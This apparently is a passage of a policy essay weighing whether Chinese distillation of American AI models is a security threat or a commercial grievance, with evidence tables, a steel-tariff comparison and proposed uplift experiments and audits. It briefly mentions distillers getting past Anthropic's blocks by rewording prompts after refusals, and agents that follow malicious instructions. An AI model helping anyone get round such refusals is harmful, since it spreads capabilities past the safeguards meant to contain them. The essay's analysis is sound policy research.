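| Test | Question it helps to answer | Expected on the security view | Expected on the commercial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities targeted | Threat | Hacking, weapons science, military planning | Office work, customer service, general programming |
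| Counterfactual uplift | Threat | Large, in dangerous skills | Small, or only in skills that sell products |
| Military end use | Threat | A system in service needs a skill traced to a US model | The military could do as well with other models |
| Domestic and allied distillers | Motive | Treatment depends on military ties and safeguards | Treatment depends on the business they threaten |
| Remedy | Motive | Reduces the harm, even at the accuser's expense | Mainly removes rivals or protects prices |
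| Audit of usage records | Motive | The accuser welcomes an independent check | The accuser publishes only its own totals |

### What the distillers asked for

The NSA, CISA and FBI believe that DeepSeek took skills from American models, including legal work, answering questions, coaching, and creative and occupational writing. Alibaba allegedly wanted help with customer service. A company that sells a chatbot would want all of these skills, but an army would have little use for most of them.

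Software engineering appears in the agencies' accounts of several companies, but it doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because it is both among the most profitable uses of AI and the basis of hacking. A security service might ask for ordinary programming answers because Claude would refuse openly malicious requests. The published lists therefore favour the commercial explanation only modestly. Thousands of prompts about exploiting security flaws, reworded each time Claude refused, would be strong evidence of a security threat.

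Cheung suggests looking at who did the distilling, whether they hid where their model came from, and which skills they took. The distiller's identity is useful evidence, since a military laboratory is more worrying than a startup. Concealment is much less useful, because a company that broke Anthropic's terms purely for profit would also hide its model's origin.

### How much the answers added

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation improves a Chinese flagship model, and the estimates expressed in words are hard to interpret. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillers develop their models in significantly less time. Cheung calls distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese AI in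 the summary of his article and "not decisive" in its conclusion. Both can be true if distillation is one of several ingredients, but a policymaker can't judge from them how large the effect is.

The gap between American and Chinese models over time provides a rough check. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, tracks the best models from each country on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Values read from a chart put the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025.

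American agencies date the earliest alleged campaigns to late 2024 and most of them to 2025 or later. Most of the narrowing in the gap therefore came before these campaigns, and the gap widened while several were under way. This is weak evidence against a large effect from distillation, because developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and American companies were also improving quickly in 2025. SCSP itself cautions that the index can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

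Some analysts would reject uplift as the measure. In a separate report on China's seven leading AI developers, CNAS (2026) argues that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they lag behind American ones. The harm to a hospital under attack depends on what the attacker's model can do, even if that model would have been only slightly worse without Claude.

That is the right approach for deciding how well the hospital should defend itself, but not for deciding what to do about distillation, because stopping distillation can remove only the danger that distillation caused. For example, CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason not to give such an agent access to a company's email, whether or not DeepSeek ever used an American model.

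### From an American model to a Chinese military system

The evidence closest to a traced military use is a 2025 paper by researchers in PLA Unit 96941. According to the Reuters review carried by AsiaOne, they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Their model could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung reports that the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

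The paper identifies a teacher model, a student model, a skill and a military user, which no procurement notice does. But it doesn't establish that the PLA put the model into service. The uplift was also probably small, because the teacher, GPT-3.5, dates from 2022. By the time the paper appeared, the researchers could have downloaded DeepSeek's V3, a much stronger model, and used it instead. Outsiders aren't sure what the unit does. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

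Other military papers are further from meeting the test. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video when its communications failed. That use is plainly military, but Reuters does not mention an American teacher model in its account. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that sorts social media posts. Claude is an American model, but the researchers proposed using the program to monitor and moderate online discussion.

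Procurement records show more recently what the PLA wants. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the House committees' report, describes a May request for comments that sought models able to write software and run AI agents on an internal military network. The request named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, whose developers are all among those accused of distillation. But the committees did not identify any actual operation that had relied on DeepSeek.

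The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that a channel linked Zhipu to the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. If the channel exists, the PLA could get help that isn't available to someone who only downloads the weights. The visits make military use of Z.AI's models more likely, but they aren't evidence of how much of those models' ability came from Claude or GPT.

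The public evidence therefore leans slightly towards a military threat but does not meet the test. Publication delays may partly explain this. Cheung notes that Chinese military journals typically publish one to two years after the work, so papers about the American models of 2025 and 2026 may not have appeared yet.

### Equal treatment of American and allied distillers

If accusers mainly care about security, they should treat distillers according to the danger each one poses. An American startup that distills Claude to build an accounting assistant is unlikely to strengthen China's military, so leaving it alone doesn't prove a double standard.

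Unlike the military argument, the argument about lost safeguards does not depend on the developer's country, because criminals can download a French open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. A fair test would be how an accuser responded if a developer in an allied country evaded Anthropic's blocks, distilled Claude and published a capable model with weak safeguards. An accuser worried about safeguards should object as strongly as it does to Moonshot. CNAS, however, limits "adversarial distillation" to work done for a foreign adversary or organisations it controls. That limit makes sense for the military argument but leaves out part of the danger from missing safeguards.

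The public cases don't settle whether distillation is a security threat or commercially motivated. Musk didn't explain how xAI got access to OpenAI's models, so xAI can't be compared closely with the Chinese companies. Anthropic's silence about American distillers has both innocent and commercial explanations.

### Whether the remedy fits the harm

Sokhansanj wants policymakers to identify the problem before choosing a remedy. If foreign competitors are getting access under false names, the government can help providers find the accounts. If the worry is that dangerous abilities are spreading, officials should first establish that distillation improves those abilities or removes safeguards.

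One way to check a proposal is to imagine that the Chinese developer had built an equally good model without training it on answers from American models. If the proposal would be just as attractive, distillation isn't the real reason for it.

The House committees' complaint about "stolen intelligence" adds little to the case for several of their recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees made 12, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures may be sensible protections against hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier. But they would be equally sensible if no Chinese company had ever distilled Claude, and they wouldn't stop the PLA or a criminal from using the models.

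Their separate recommendations on sharing threat information and penalizing illicit extraction depend on distillation. The companies' proposals are similarly mixed, since sharing signs of fraudulent accounts is much better suited to the harm than a general ban on distillation would be.

### The steel tariffs of 2018

The United States faced a similar question when it investigated steel imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Earlier investigations under the law had generally considered only the needs of national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commerce Determines Steel and Aluminum Imports Threaten to Impair National Security*. The Secretary of Commerce took a broader view. He found that steel imports were "weakening our internal economy", and wanted them reduced until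 American mills could run at 80% or more of capacity, the rate his department considered necessary for the industry's long-term survival.

In the Department of Defense's *Response to Steel and Aluminum Policy Recommendations*, Defense Secretary James Mattis estimated that the military needed about 3% of US steel production and about 3% of US aluminium production. He did not believe that the findings affected the department's ability to get the metal it needed. Jacobson (2018) pointed out that American production was more than 30 times what the department required. Even a war that increased military demand tenfold would have used less than a third of the steel.

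Mattis still agreed that imports based on unfair trade practices impaired national security, because deliberate damage to American industry was a risk in itself. But he preferred targeted tariffs to global ones and worried about the effect on allies. He also wanted the steel industry's managers and union leaders to understand that any protection was conditional. President Trump nevertheless imposed a 25% tariff on steel from most countries.

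"National security" could mean a specific military need or the general health of an industry. Steelmakers had a strong claim only under the second meaning, and so does the argument that distillation threatens security by taking revenue from American AI research. If lost revenue alone is enough, almost any successful foreign competitor is a security threat, and no evidence could show otherwise. Officials could guard against this by asking the Department of Defense which of its needs the losses endanger, and by how much.

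The comparison with steel works less well for the other security arguments. The steel question was whether the United States would have enough, but distillation also raises the question of what China's armed forces or criminals might gain. A small number of answers could matter if they taught a dangerous skill, so a low percentage like the one for steel wouldn't rule out a security threat.

### How the present evidence scores

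As of October, SCSP was still describing the numbers of exchanges as allegations by the providers that nobody had independently verified. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other companies and the authorities, which is better than keeping everything to itself, but falls short of an independent audit. With that included, the six tests come out as follows:

| Test | Score on public evidence | What would change the score |
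|---|---|---|
| Capabilities targeted | Leans commercial | Bulk requests for hacking or weapons skills |
| Counterfactual uplift | Unmeasured in flagships; small experiments lean commercial | A large difference between matched students |
| Military end use | Leans slightly towards security | A system in service that other models couldn't support |
| Domestic and allied distillers | Undecided | Totals by country, or a comparable allied case |
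| Remedy | Mixed | Companies backing measures that cost them sales |
| Audit of usage records | Not yet met | Published results from an independent auditor |

Uplift and military end use matter most to the decision, so these scores shouldn't simply be added up. A firm result on either could outweigh the results of the other five tests, but the evidence on both is thin.

### A government study of uplift

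Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, whether already available open-weight models could provide the same uplift, and which kinds of access to a model matter most. He accepts that stronger measures could be justified if the study found a meaningful safety risk.

CAISI already tests finished Chinese models, but these tests can't show where a skill came from. To find that out, CAISI would need to train models itself. CNAS has explained why it isn't practical to repeat the training of a real Chinese flagship model with and without answers from American models. Even if the developer handed over its model and data, the distilled answers are scattered across several American providers, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that training runs of this size will cost more than $1 billion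 by 2027.

A smaller experiment could avoid most of these obstacles:

1. CAISI takes several copies of an open model that has finished its initial training but hasn't yet learned to reason at length.
2. It chooses problems in programming, cybersecurity and a subject with no obvious security use.
3. It collects answers from an American frontier model, from the best open-weight models, and from the student model itself, keeping only the student's correct ones.
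4. It trains one copy on each set of answers, using the same number of tokens.
5. It gives every copy the same amount of reinforcement learning.
6. It tests the copies on private tasks before and after the reinforcement learning.

The uplift is the final score of the copy trained on the American model's answers, minus the best final score among the other copies. The test before reinforcement learning matters because an early advantage may disappear later. If the copy trained on those answers leads by 12 points in that test and by 2 points at the end, the answers mainly gave it a quicker start.

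To measure how much time distillation saves, CAISI could keep training the model copies that did not use distilled data until they caught up with those that did. On a cluster of 2,000 chips, an extra 20,000 chip-hours would mean a delay of ten hours, while an extra 20 million would mean more than a year. Officials could then compare the extra computing and time with the effect of export controls.

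The tests would need to be large enough to detect a small advantage. If about 40% of attempts succeed, and CAISI wants the difference between two students to be at least twice its standard error, the number of independent tasks it needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)}{(d/2)^2}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $d$ is the difference. For a difference of four percentage points, this gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.02², or 1,200 tasks. An evaluation with 41 tasks, like the one that American and British testers used to compare exploit-building skills, could easily miss it. Giving both students the same tasks and repeating each attempt would reduce the number somewhat.

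The choice of teacher and training recipe would also affect the result. If CAISI used a poor recipe, it would underestimate what Moonshot can get from Claude. It could start with the methods of OpenThoughts and Olmo, which Lambert considers the leading open projects of this kind. It could also try several American teachers, since the strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and ask the providers for their models' full reasoning traces. A student trained on the full traces would give a rough upper limit on the gain from distillation, since distillers probably get less than the full traces.

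Even a careful experiment wouldn't give an exact figure for Kimi K3, because a small model that reasons poorly usually has more to gain from distillation than a flagship. CAISI could reduce this problem by repeating the experiment with student models of several sizes. If the gain shrank steadily as the students got larger, a big effect on flagships would be less likely. CNAS also warns that a result based on today's methods may not hold for later ones, such as using an American model to grade very long tasks.

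CNAS also recommends studying what Chinese developers say about distillation and mapping the resellers that provide access to American models, both of which are cheaper than such experiments. As an example of what developers say, it quotes the Fudan University researcher Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This research could show how common distillation is, what it costs and whether developers think it works, but not how much it improves their models.

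### Confidential audits

An independent auditor could check the providers' accusations without publishing customers' conversations. Toner describes a suitable arrangement in her proposals for greater transparency about AI development, though she doesn't apply it to distillation records. The auditor would work inside the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement, so sensitive information would stay largely under the company's control.

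The auditor could draw a random sample of the accounts that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, then a random sample of exchanges from each. Trained reviewers would record which skill each exchange concerned and whether it looked like data collection, ordinary work or a reseller's unrelated traffic, and the auditor could publish the percentages. A simple random sample of 2,000 of the 13 million exchanges would be accurate to within about two percentage points. In practice, the auditor would need a larger sample because exchanges from the same account resemble each other.

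The reviewers would sometimes be unsure whether an exchange was distillation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each of the common methods for extracting reasoning also has harmless uses. The auditor could check how often reviewers made mistakes by mixing in exchanges from known researchers and business customers without telling them which these were. If the reviewers flagged a fifth of these legitimate exchanges as distillation, readers would know to treat the main figure with caution.

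The audit should also cover American and allied customers that Anthropic suspects of distillation. Totals by country would help show whether suspected distillers are treated equally regardless of country, and a breakdown by targeted skill would show whether they wanted hacking abilities or customer-service scripts.

The records could also improve the training experiment. A provider that logged a campaign has the answers the distiller received. CAISI could remove unrelated people's conversations, train a student on those answers, and compare it with one trained on an open model's answers to the same prompts. One provider has only part of what a distiller collected, but the experiment would at least measure the value of a real campaign's data. The accusing provider would have to hand over evidence that might show the campaign achieved little, so its willingness to cooperate would also be informative.

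### Evidence the public can't see

Supporters of stronger action may plausibly object that the best evidence is secret. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report. Just Security explains that officials usually base sanctions and Entity List decisions on undisclosed records, which often include intelligence.

AI developers routinely train a model with and without a new set of data to see whether the data helps. Moonshot may have done this with Claude's answers. American intelligence agencies might have a copy of the results, which would show how much Claude's answers improved Moonshot's model, something outsiders can't work out.

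Secret evidence could also resolve the dispute about Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in September that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The models' release dates left little time for this. Intelligence about when and how Moonshot used Claude's answers could greatly weaken that objection, but the agencies haven't published any.

Classified evidence of a threat may exist, so a lack of public proof doesn't show that the threat is small. But that possibility isn't a good reason to assume the threat is large, because classified files could also contain evidence that distillation added little. Outsiders have some reason to be cautious about the agencies' conclusions, since the advisory listed a Claude model as a source for DeepSeek during a period that ended before the model was released.

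Officials can often publish a conclusion without revealing how they reached it. The House committees did this when they stated how confident they were in the link between Z.AI and the PLA unit. The intelligence agencies could likewise state whether they know of a Chinese military system that depends on a skill gained through distillation, how confident they are, and whether they checked that other available models couldn't do the same job. A high-confidence finding that such a system exists would be far more informative than another count of exchanges.

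If even that would expose a source, the government could show the evidence to technical experts with security clearances who work for neither the agencies nor the AI companies, and publish their verdict. Huizenga's bill would also make some of the material public through its report to Congress. For outsiders to take the report's findings on distillation seriously, the government would need to state in it which alternatives it compared and how it estimated the difference.
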